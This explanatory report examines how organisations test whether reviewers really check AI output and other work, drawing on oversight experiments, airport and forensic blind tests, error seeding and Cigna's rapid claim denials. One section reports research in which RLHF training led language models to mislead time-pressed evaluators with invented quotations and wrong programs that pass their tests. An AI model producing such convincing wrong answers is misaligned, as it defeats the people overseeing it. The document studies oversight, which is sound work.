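Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, described most fully in the extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025). In the first, 192 people recruited online answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They got 55% right on their own. They then spent about seven minutes per question talking to GPT-3.5, which had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments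 for both answers.

After the conversations, participants were right 71% of the time. The AI had helped them, but they would have scored 75% by copying its original answers. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, and only the group that scored 69% did significantly worse than the AI alone. The arguments seemed to help on the questions the AI had got wrong, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

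Each participant faced one question that the AI had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, a hit rate of 38%. Judging by the overall average, they also rejected about 18% of the AI's correct answers. Their d′ was therefore roughly 0.6, well below the 1.1 of the experts who rated teaching videos. The 72 successes also somewhat overstate the participants' ability. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had supported the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant had got the AI to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against an AI whose mistakes are consistent with one another.

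### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

Seven minutes without other sources gives people little chance to check an answer, so the main experiment allowed more time and online research. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions in much the same four fields over several weeks. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and adjusted their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave their final estimates. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

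Half of the participants also got a list of questions to research that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI output.

| How participants reached an answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer, then online research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and its list of questions, then online research | 73% |
| Online research only (ten people) | 73% |
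| Approving every GPT-4 answer, for comparison | 75% |

The list made no significant difference overall. Among the first 67 participants, scores were slightly lower with the list. This disadvantage disappeared in the second group, whose members earned $15 extra for each correct answer and had somewhat different instructions. The list itself was mediocre. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the list's suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

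The ten people without AI did about as well as everyone else. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others did little better than guessing. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but their scores suggest that a non-expert could sometimes find the right answer online.

After their research, participants who had seen GPT-4's answer were on average more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong, and across all the questions the research moved them towards the correct answers on average. Their written explanations suggest that confidence in wrong answers rose because many participants found nothing that contradicted GPT-4 and took this as support. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

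Finding no contradiction is good evidence that an output is correct only if the search would have found one had the output been wrong. Suppose a quarter of the AI's Lithuanian summaries are wrong, and Falk looks up a few words from each original. Her search exposes one in five of the wrong summaries and never casts doubt on a correct one. When she finds nothing, the chance that the summary is right rises from 75% to 79%. If she now feels certain, her judgment of that summary is less accurate than it was before she searched.

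Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Some of the deference was reasonable, because someone who cannot answer a question does well to side with a source that is right three times in four. Participants who do this get a decent score, but the organisation paying for a review just gets the AI's answers back. A hit rate would show this problem, which overall accuracy hides.

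Recchia and colleagues write that one can conclude little from their null result about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They tested two simple aids, with lay judges answering two-choice questions. They did not try a debate over several turns, which other researchers have found better than listening to one AI that argues for the wrong side half the time. Expert judges might also do better. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any scalable oversight method, with human judges and a leading AI model, had beaten open consultancy. An office that wants to rely on one of these methods would have to test it on its own reviewers.

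AI assistance can work well when reviewers can check what it points to. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for US courts, which review millions of default judgments a year. It compares each case with the legal requirements and cites its sources for an expert user. On requirements that involve a lot of searching through documents, it cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34% compared with unassisted review. Falk would benefit in the same way from a citation to page nine of a bank statement, but not from one to a paragraph in Lithuanian.

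### Training that may make errors harder to see

Reviewers face a further difficulty if the AI was trained on ratings from people like them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate an AI's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the AI to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. If the raters overlook certain errors, this training may reward answers that contain those errors but look right.

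*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage of several thousand words. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program and could run their own tests on it. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved many more of the wrong outputs afterward.

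| Outputs | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about a text, trained on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers about a text, trained on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Computer programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators' hit rate on the texts fell from more than half to about a third. The trained model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented quotations and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The evaluators spent about as much time as before or slightly more, so carelessness does not explain the change.

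These evaluators mainly lacked time. The answer key for the texts came from people who had read the same passages without a time limit, so a reader with more time could have caught the errors. The experiment is therefore better evidence about rushed reviewers than about reviewers who lack the necessary knowledge.

It also has a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the training had cut off the passages so early that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that assigned the rewards was not given the passage at all. Under these conditions the AI could learn little except how to sound right. Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three training set-ups with full passages, a newer model and some other changes.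 Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they did not find the sign of trouble they had been looking for, which was rewards going up while accuracy goes down.

They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, to make the design realistic, but the original paper doesn't mention it. The approval rates are still good evidence that people under time pressure accept well-argued wrong answers, but not that ordinary training makes an AI produce such answers, or produce them as often as the table suggests.

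### Solutions with known flaws

A test of this kind needs material with errors that the tester knows about but the reviewer cannot easily spot. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five sets of long solutions. Experts checked the correct solutions and marked the errors in the others.

| Set | Contents | Where the flaws come from |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems in mathematics, science and finance | An AI altered expert solutions, and the researchers reviewed each change |
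| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical questions | GPT-4's own mistakes, annotated by two clinicians |
| CELS | 452 arguments on law, surgery and Lojban | The AI's own mistakes, marked sentence by sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 questions in biology, chemistry and physics | Deceptive solutions drafted by an AI, most of them revised by experts |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | Bugs an AI put in, confirmed by running the program |

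The GPQA set comes closest to Falk's Lithuanian settlement. The researchers asked experts, most with a relevant PhD, for errors that would fool even a non-expert who had time to search the internet. They also asked for one clear first error in each solution, so that a tester can ask the reviewer to point to it.

Pointing to the error is a much harder test than saying "right" or "wrong". A reviewer who rejects half of all solutions at random catches half of the flawed ones. If she also has to guess which of ten steps is faulty, she succeeds with only 5% of the flawed solutions. A correct verdict can also rest on bad reasoning. Python650 includes AI-written arguments about whether each program works. The annotators found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the correct verdict, though the AI had sometimes been told which side to argue. In four of the altered mathematical solutions,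 the planted error still led to the correct final answer, so a reviewer who looked only at the result would have approved them.

The answer key becomes less certain as the questions get harder. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question and could look things up, yet each agreed with the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time. Neither clinician chose the official answer on 97 of the 319 questions, which Recchia and colleagues flagged as unreliable. In the arguments about surgery, at least one of two reviewers objected to 1,077 sentences, but both objected to only 598. A tester who counted all 1,077 as errors would mark down a reviewer for what may be a difference of opinion.

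The sets are public, and their flaws come from 2023 and 2024 models or from experts working on those models' drafts. They are useful for comparing oversight methods, but for a particular office they are mostly a template for building its own set, using its own documents and someone who can understand them. For Falk, a Lithuanian translator could prepare twenty settlements in a few days and mark exactly where each wrong summary departs from the original.

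### Moving the check to a machine

In some fields, a computer can check the long part of the work, so nobody has to judge it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It consists of 17 million lines, too many for a person to read, in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified "both the statement and the proof" as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

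The program that checks the work is very different from the one that produces it, so the check is not circular. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, applies fixed logical rules and looks for gaps. It applies the rules as strictly on line 16 million as on line 1, and a persuasive argument has no effect on it. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another.

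People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they mean. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of one half. A proof about only the first billion zeros could also pass Lean, but would leave the hypothesis open. The risk of such a mismatch was small here because people had written the statement before the proof existed, in a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025). According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the checkers confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the version in Mathlib and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

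Human reviewers therefore had to check only a short statement and the definitions behind it, instead of 17 million lines. A mathematician can check these without being able to find the proof or even follow it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" while noting that no human understands it yet.

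Most office, medical and legal work has no such checker, because nobody can formally specify what makes the output correct. A program can verify that Falk's drafts add up the monthly income properly and apply the right threshold, but it cannot prove that a deposit labelled "adjustment March" is a back payment, since that depends on what an employer meant. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that a summary can contain only true statements from its source and still reverse the source's meaning by leaving things out. It cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries in which omissions were more than twice as common as invented content (3.45% against 1.47%).

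Partial checks are still useful. *Flow-by-Flow* describes an appeal in which a lawyer had cited court cases that did not exist, and the trial court had relied on them. A database lookup would have caught this in seconds, but it would not have shown whether a real case supported the lawyer's argument. Someone with legal training would still have had to read the case. Giving this reading to a second AI does not solve the problem, because the organisation then needs to know how many errors the second AI misses.

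If the housing office automated the sums, it would no longer learn much about Falk by planting arithmetic errors in a test, because the program would stop them before they reached her. It should then plant errors that are left to her judgment, such as a back payment under an unclear label. For the Lithuanian settlements, the office would do better to pay a translator than to test her.

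## Planted errors in the daily work of inspectors and laboratories

The idea of testing inspectors with known errors is much older than AI. In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent, quoted in Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later*, noted that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to make industrial inspectors and people monitoring radar more efficient. Airports, crime laboratories, cancer screening and a medical journal have since done something similar. Anyone who plants an error has to make it look real and remove it before it does harm.

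### Fictitious threats in airport X-rays

Airport screeners almost never see a bomb, so they never learn how good they are at finding one. The rarity also makes them worse at it, because people tend to miss things that rarely occur. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag.

Screeners who suspect a threat press a button, and the screen shows whether the threat was fictitious. If it was, they examine the bag again without it. Otherwise, the bag is inspected further, for example by hand. Screeners who do not respond to a projected image in time see a message that they missed it, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. Missing a planted threat endangers nobody because it exists only on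 the screen.

US airports were introducing the system when Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that aviation officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent. It is still in use in the UK, where rules require it for cabin baggage, according to *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, a page from QinetiQ, the contractor that manages the images. The Department for Transport's list of approved image sets, *Threat image projection library software*, dates from June 2025.

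Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed almost 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019. The software added a threat to the images of 2.9% of the bags. The researchers wanted to know how many projected threats it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones, given that some screeners get easier images by chance. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. A reliability of 0.7 is usually enough for comparing groups. Decisions about one person, such as sending someone to retraining, call for at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

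| Reliability | Projected threats needed per screener, first half-year | Projected threats needed per screener, eighth half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

Screeners saw an average of 345 projected threats per half-year, and none saw as many as 728 in the eighth half-year. The number needed to measure differences between screeners rose because the average hit rate climbed above 90%, which left little difference to measure. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport had only about a thousand for each type of machine and replaced as few as 10% a year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

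If the housing office planted errors at the same rate of 2.9%, about 104 of Irene Falk's 3,600 drafts in a quarter would contain one. At seven minutes each, these drafts would take up about 12 hours of her time, whereas a screener loses only seconds on each projected threat. The airport's reliability figures would not apply directly to her, because they depend on how much the reviewers in a group differ from one another.

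Screeners face consequences mainly for a low average hit rate rather than for a single miss. At many airports under EU rules, screeners below a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass an image test before they return to the X-ray machine. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks scores every month and sends officers below a secret target to remedial training.

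*Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found large gaps in the TSA's programme. Almost 14% of airports submitted no TIP results in the 2013 fiscal year. The TIP software was incompatible with some new X-ray machines and stayed off on them for an extended period. During this time, the TSA could truthfully say that it tested its screeners with planted threats, although nobody was doing so at some airports. GAO has since marked its recommendation to collect complete results as implemented.

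Another weakness is that planted threats can look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport. About a third showed a threat that passed through another object, lay at an odd angle, or was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images where the software had put the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag. Screeners who learn to look for such oddities could score well without getting better at finding bombs. In a later simulation, threats that aligned poorly with the rest of the bag were slightly easier to find.

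The system also measures only the hit rate. It counts how often screeners reject bags without a projected threat, but many of these bags contain too much liquid or a laptop that should have been taken out, so rejecting them is not a false alarm. Some systems insert pictures of whole bags that staff have prepared, with or without a threat. These systems can also measure false alarms, and staff can remove unrealistic pictures before screeners see them.

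### Covert tests at the checkpoint

In a covert test, a person posing as a passenger tries to get a mock bomb or a banned weapon past an airport checkpoint. The best-known results come from the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, who audits the TSA from outside. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that TSA staff had failed 67 of 70 such tests, according to officials who knew the results. One tester set off a metal detector, but the officer who then patted the tester down did not find the fake explosive taped to the tester's back.

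The inspector general never published the figures. The public summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies* (2015), says that the tests covered body scanners and their software as well as the officers. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the tests took place at eight airports and that the inspector general blamed technology, human error and the TSA's procedures. The 96% failure rate therefore applies to the whole checkpoint, not to the officers alone.

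Officials also disagreed somewhat about how hard such tests should be. In 2013, the head of the TSA called its testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. The inspector general stressed that the testers in 2015 had no "special knowledge or training", according to Techdirt's *TSA*. If that is right, an ordinary attacker could have done about as well.

Under US law, an officer who fails a covert test must immediately stop performing the tested task and complete remedial training before returning to it. After the 2015 results, the TSA also put nearly all its screeners through an eight-hour course. The inspector general, John Roth (2016), called the results "troubling and disappointing" in his Senate testimony, *Frustrated Travelers*, but praised the response, which included a list of 22 major corrective actions. A year after the tests, 21 of those actions remained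 open.

Results were still poor in 2017, with a failure rate of around 80% according to a source quoted by ABC News and cited in International Airport Review's *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. The inspector general tested checkpoints again after the TSA began letting passengers keep their shoes on in July 2025. These tests found that the scanners could not screen shoes effectively, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*, so training officers would not correct the problem.

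The response to the latest tests was much worse than in 2015. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* (2026) reports that the tests found a fault, but the department restricted this key finding to 13 people, none of them in the leadership of the TSA, which ran the scanners. The inspector general issued the final report in November 2025. The homeland security secretary later told lawmakers that all its recommendations were in place, but by March 2026 the inspector general had received no evidence of this and still counted them as unresolved.

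The TSA also runs its own covert tests, which show how easily a test can stop being blind. Local staff carried out about 6,500 a year. In 2015, the TSA hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than they had in the local tests. TSA officials suspected that some screeners had known about the local tests. Staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had difficulty finding testers the screeners would not recognise, and some had borrowed new recruits or FBI employees. The gap between the contractor's and local results later shrank, which TSA officials attributed to closer contact with the people responsible for the local tests.

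Two TSA offices still ran covert tests in 2019, and GAO found that only one had a new process that produced good-quality results. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* testimony (2019), that office redesigned its tests in 2016 to make them more consistent across airports, and also recruited employees with expertise in statistics and engineering.

### Why the two airport tests disagree

The screeners at the European airport in Buser's study took both kinds of test. In 1,184 covert tests with a real object hidden in a bag, they found 79% of the objects. Screeners whose hit rate on projected threats was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a real object. An earlier study by other researchers found a moderate correlation between the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another.

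But the screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real objects, so an airport whose screeners catch 90% of projected threats should not expect them to catch 90% of real ones. Projected threats are better for comparing screeners or tracking a group over time than for estimating how many bombs would get through.

Covert tests use real objects, but each one requires a tester and some planning, so the researchers had an average of only 2.5 per screener over four years, compared with about a thousand projected threats. Two or three tests are too few to rank screeners fairly. The result also depends heavily on difficulty, since the odds of finding an object in the hardest category were about one eighth of those in the easiest.

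A projected threat tests only whether a screener notices an object in an X-ray image, while a covert test can also include the body scanner, the bag search and the pat-down. This difference helps explain why screeners found 79% of the objects in Europe while US checkpoints stopped only three of 70. The European figure leaves out objects that testers carried on their bodies.

Buser and colleagues give another reason not to rely on projected threats alone. A screener who has only ever seen fictitious threats may assume that a bag is safe once the screen shows that no image was projected. Similarly, if the office told Falk straight away which odd drafts were tests, she might come to treat every odd draft as a test and pay less attention to the real ones.

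### Blind cases in a crime laboratory

Crime laboratories must pass regular proficiency tests to keep their accreditation, but their analysts know when they are taking one. In September 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas began mixing made-up cases into the real ones. By late 2016, its blind tests covered five sections, including biology and fingerprints, according to the center's statement (2016).

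The laboratory's quality division makes up a case to which it knows the answer and submits it as ordinary evidence. Before starting, staff studied how real evidence reached each section so that they could imitate it. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* explains that the laboratory's case managers also helped, because they stand between the people who request tests and the analysts who carry them out. Without this separation, an analyst could ring the investigator for details and find out that the case was made up.

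Hund, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that the quality division submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018. The laboratory completed 901 of them, and analysts identified 51 of those, about 6%, as tests. The true share may be higher, because an analyst who suspects a test may not mention it. Still, the programme was a good deal closer to blind than one in which analysts know the test date in advance.

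Some of the samples let the laboratory check for false alarms as well as misses. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* describes 317 blind cases, of which 89 contained no alcohol. The other 228 had one of five concentrations, the lowest being 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the legal limit for drivers in Texas.

By 2018, the laboratory had reported no errors in any blind test, according to Forensic Resources' *Houston, in the blind*. Its analysts could not have done better in announced tests, so blind testing had not yet shown a difference between blind and announced results. Results from the firearms section are harder to interpret. Between December 2015 and June 2021, its examiners completed 51 blind cases with 570 analyses and comparisons, and none of the results was unsatisfactory. However, when the correct answer was a definite match or exclusion,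 they called 40.3% of the comparisons inconclusive.

An inconclusive result may be justified when a bullet is damaged, but an examiner could also avoid every error by calling every comparison inconclusive. Similarly, Falk at the housing office might refer a planted draft to her manager without saying what was wrong with it, and the tester needs to decide before the test whether that counts as a hit. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt, because a section that fails in almost 6% of its cases would still have a 5% chance of handling 51 in a row without a failure.

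A blind case goes through the laboratory's intake, storage and reporting as well as the analysis, so the Houston centre presents the programme as a test of its whole system. If a result is wrong, the laboratory has to find out which step caused the error before it retrains anyone.

### A yearly test for people who read Pap smears

US law requires individual people to be tested in one branch of medicine, the examination of Pap smears. A Pap smear is a slide of cervical cells that a specialist examines under a microscope for cancer and its early stages. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a laboratory must ensure that each person who examines these slides takes and passes a test at least once a year. Most of the neighbouring rules in eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* set a passing score for the laboratory as a whole. In bacteriology, for example, a laboratory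 needs a score of at least 80%, regardless of who did the work.

The cytology test is a legal precedent for checking what a person can do. A laboratory cannot satisfy the rule with a diploma or twenty years of experience. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cytology; gynecologic examinations* allows the organisers to take the test's ten glass slides from the archives of working laboratories, so candidates can examine real patients' cells and the test needs no invented material.

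Candidates must score 90%, and the scoring depends partly on how dangerous an error is. A candidate loses points for calling cancer or a high-grade precursor normal, so one such error means failing even if the other nine answers are perfect. Anyone who misses the test without an acceptable excuse scores zero.

After a first failure, the person takes another ten-slide test. After a second, the laboratory must provide training and have someone re-examine the person's slides until the person passes a 20-slide test. After a third, the person must stop examining slides immediately and may start again only after more training and another test. Inspectors enforce the rule. The *Statement of Deficiencies* (2024) for one laboratory records that a supervisor had not obtained a passing score for 2022 and no longer worked there.

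Nationwide testing began only in 2005, under a law passed in 1988. Professional bodies such as the College of American Pathologists soon disputed the test's validity. They argued that ten slides a year were too few to identify incompetent readers reliably, and that the test was unlike normal practice because readers worked alone instead of looking at difficult slides with colleagues.

A simplified calculation, in which every slide counts equally and a candidate may get one of the ten wrong, can test the objection about the number of slides. Someone who normally gets 95% of slides right would fail about 9% of the time. Someone who normally gets only 80% right would pass about 38% of the time and would have a 61% chance of passing within two attempts. With 20 slides and two errors allowed, the weaker reader's chance of passing falls to 21%, while the stronger reader's hardly changes. The critics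 were right that the test is imprecise, but that is at least as much a reason to add slides as to drop the test.

The test is not blind either, so a reader who passes may still hurry through the slides on an ordinary afternoon.

### Errors planted in scientific papers

Journals ask other researchers to review a paper before publishing it. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues reported that they had planted eight weaknesses in a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. On average, the reviewers commented on two.

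A larger trial at the same journal tested whether training would help. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 reviewers to one of two kinds of short training or to no training. Each reviewer was asked to assess three papers, each with nine major errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine errors (29%) in the first paper, before the training, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

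The error reviewers noticed most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. An editor who received one of the milder reviews could easily have taken it as a sign that the paper was sound.

Immediately after the training, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained one. According to a summary of the trial by ASAPbio, a group that seeks to reform scientific publishing, this advantage was no longer apparent six months later. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, concluded from ten studies that training reviewers may slightly improve their detection of errors.

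The trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Since every paper in the trial had serious flaws, they may have become better at judging papers or just stricter.

A low count does not necessarily mean that reviewers missed the remaining errors, since someone who finds a fatal flaw early may see no reason to list the others. An office can avoid this problem by planting one error per draft. The reviewers also faced no consequences for what they missed, because this was a research trial, not a standing programme. Scientific publishing probably resembles Falk's work most closely of the fields described here, since its reviewers also have to find faults of reasoning and evidence in a written text.

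### Estimating how many errors remain

Planted errors can also help to estimate how many real errors nobody has found. Harlan Mills, a programmer at IBM, proposed this for software in 1972, according to QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part I*. Someone plants S errors in a program, and testers who do not know where they are look for faults. Suppose they find s of the planted errors and n real ones. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, the share of planted errors they find should be about the same as the share of real errors:

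s/S ≈ n/N

Here N is the unknown total of real errors. Rearranging gives:

N ≈ nS/s

In a teaching example from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted errors and 219 real ones. The estimated total of real errors is 219 × 100/73, or 300, which leaves an estimated 81 undetected. The program also still contains the 27 planted errors the testers missed, which must be removed before anyone uses it.

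The office could use the same formula to decide between the two readings of Falk's log. Suppose it re-decides her 72 changes and finds that 36 of them corrected real errors. It also plants 20 errors in the same period, and she catches four. The estimated number of real errors is 36 × 20/4, or 180, so about 144 wrong drafts went out under her name. The estimate is rough, because the total would have been 240 if she had caught three planted errors and 144 if she had caught five.

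GeeksforGeeks' *Mills' Error Seeding Model* states the method's assumption that planted and real errors are equally likely to be found. This is often doubtful. If Falk caught planted errors twice as often as real ones, the office would estimate 180 errors when there were 360. Airports have found that screeners catch more projected threats than real objects, though the difference is smaller than in this example. Invented errors tend to be more clear-cut than the ones that cause trouble, so an office should probably treat the result as a lower bound.

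Software engineers also developed a version that needs no planted errors. One person lists the real errors they find, and these take the place of the planted ones. A second person then searches the same material without seeing the list. If a colleague had listed 30 real errors in Falk's drafts, and Falk had independently found 36, including six of those 30, the estimated total would again be 36 × 30/6, or 180. The listed errors are realistic because nobody planted them. But if some errors are hard for everyone to find and both caseworkers tend to miss them, this method also gives too low a total.

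### From X-rays to AI output

The covert tests at US airports already involve people who act on a machine's output. The body scanners' software draws a box wherever it detects something unusual, on a generic outline of a body rather than a picture of the passenger, and the officer has to find out what is there. If the software draws no box, the officer has little reason to search. The tester therefore needs to record whether the software or the officer failed.

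The EDPS recommends "anomaly injections" for testing reviewers of AI decisions, and the Dutch authority recommends "mystery shopping", but neither describes a programme in operation. An office that follows this advice could withdraw its planted errors as airports withdraw their fictitious threats. Its software would hold back every planted draft after Falk has decided on it, so that no family receives a false refusal.

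The office would also have to decide when to tell her the result. Immediate feedback, as on the X-ray machine, would let her learn from each miss while the file was still fresh in her mind. It would also teach her what planted drafts look like, so the office would have to keep inventing new ones. Houston's analysts got no such feedback after each case, which probably helped keep the tests hidden but meant they could not learn from mistakes they didn't hear about.

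## What review records and failure investigations show

Planting errors takes preparation, but an office that reviews AI output already has records of its reviews. An auditor can use Irene Falk's log to work out how often she overrides the AI, how long she takes, how she compares with her colleagues and, in some cases, how her decisions turned out.

Extreme values of these figures can prove that no real review took place, even though none of the figures is a hit rate. Less extreme values usually have a possible innocent explanation that the auditor has to rule out.

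| Record | Damning | Ambiguous | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | No overrides in thousands of outputs, although a sample shows that the AI errs | A low, steady rate such as Falk's 2% | The AI is seldom wrong |
| Time per decision | Less time than it takes to open the file | Enough time to read the file | The reviewer read the file earlier, or checked a batch of identical cases together |
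| Variation between reviewers | One reviewer never overrides, although the software allocates drafts at random | Moderate differences | Some reviewers get harder cases |
| Later outcomes | Many approved outputs turn out wrong when someone re-examines a random sample | Few appeals, or many successful ones | The people who appeal have unusually strong cases |

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known case of very short review times concerns Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compares the test or treatment on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. If they do not match, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported from internal company records that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this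 way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

With an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors could have reviewed only a small share carefully. At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent all of that time reading claims for one minute each, they would have read 6,000, or 2%. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months. Reviewing those at the seven minutes Falk has for each draft would have taken about seven years of full-time work.

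Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company described PxDx as a simple process for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments. It said the process speeds up payments, takes place after treatment, and uses neither AI nor an algorithm.

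This explanation has some merit, because if a mismatch between two codes always justified a denial, reviewers would not need to read the patient's file and 1.2 seconds would be enough. But whether a test was medically necessary can depend on facts the codes leave out. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test showing that a patient, Nick van Terheyden, lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records did not show an earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read the medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

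Patients who sued Cigna in July 2023 alleged that its doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a request, though its policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that doctors did operate the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) took the patients' allegations as true, as courts must at that stage, so it did not decide whether the 1.2-second figure is right. The judge found that a plan promising a medical director's decision does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

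The judge allowed the patients to pursue their claim that Cigna had breached its duties as administrator of their plans. He dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified specific enough plan terms. Three of the six patients could not challenge the use of PxDx. Cigna's medical officer stated that the company sends a separate letter with every PxDx denial and had sent none to these three. The patients had no evidence to the contrary.

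The case is still open. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, lawyers for both sides reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action run until March 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### Low override rates in Spain and Poland

Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer asks the victim questions and enters her answers, and the software returns a level between no risk and extreme risk. Officers can raise the level by hand. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the software's result in 95% of cases. The level affects the protection a victim gets, since police check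 only occasionally on women at the lowest levels and give those at the highest an alarm button.

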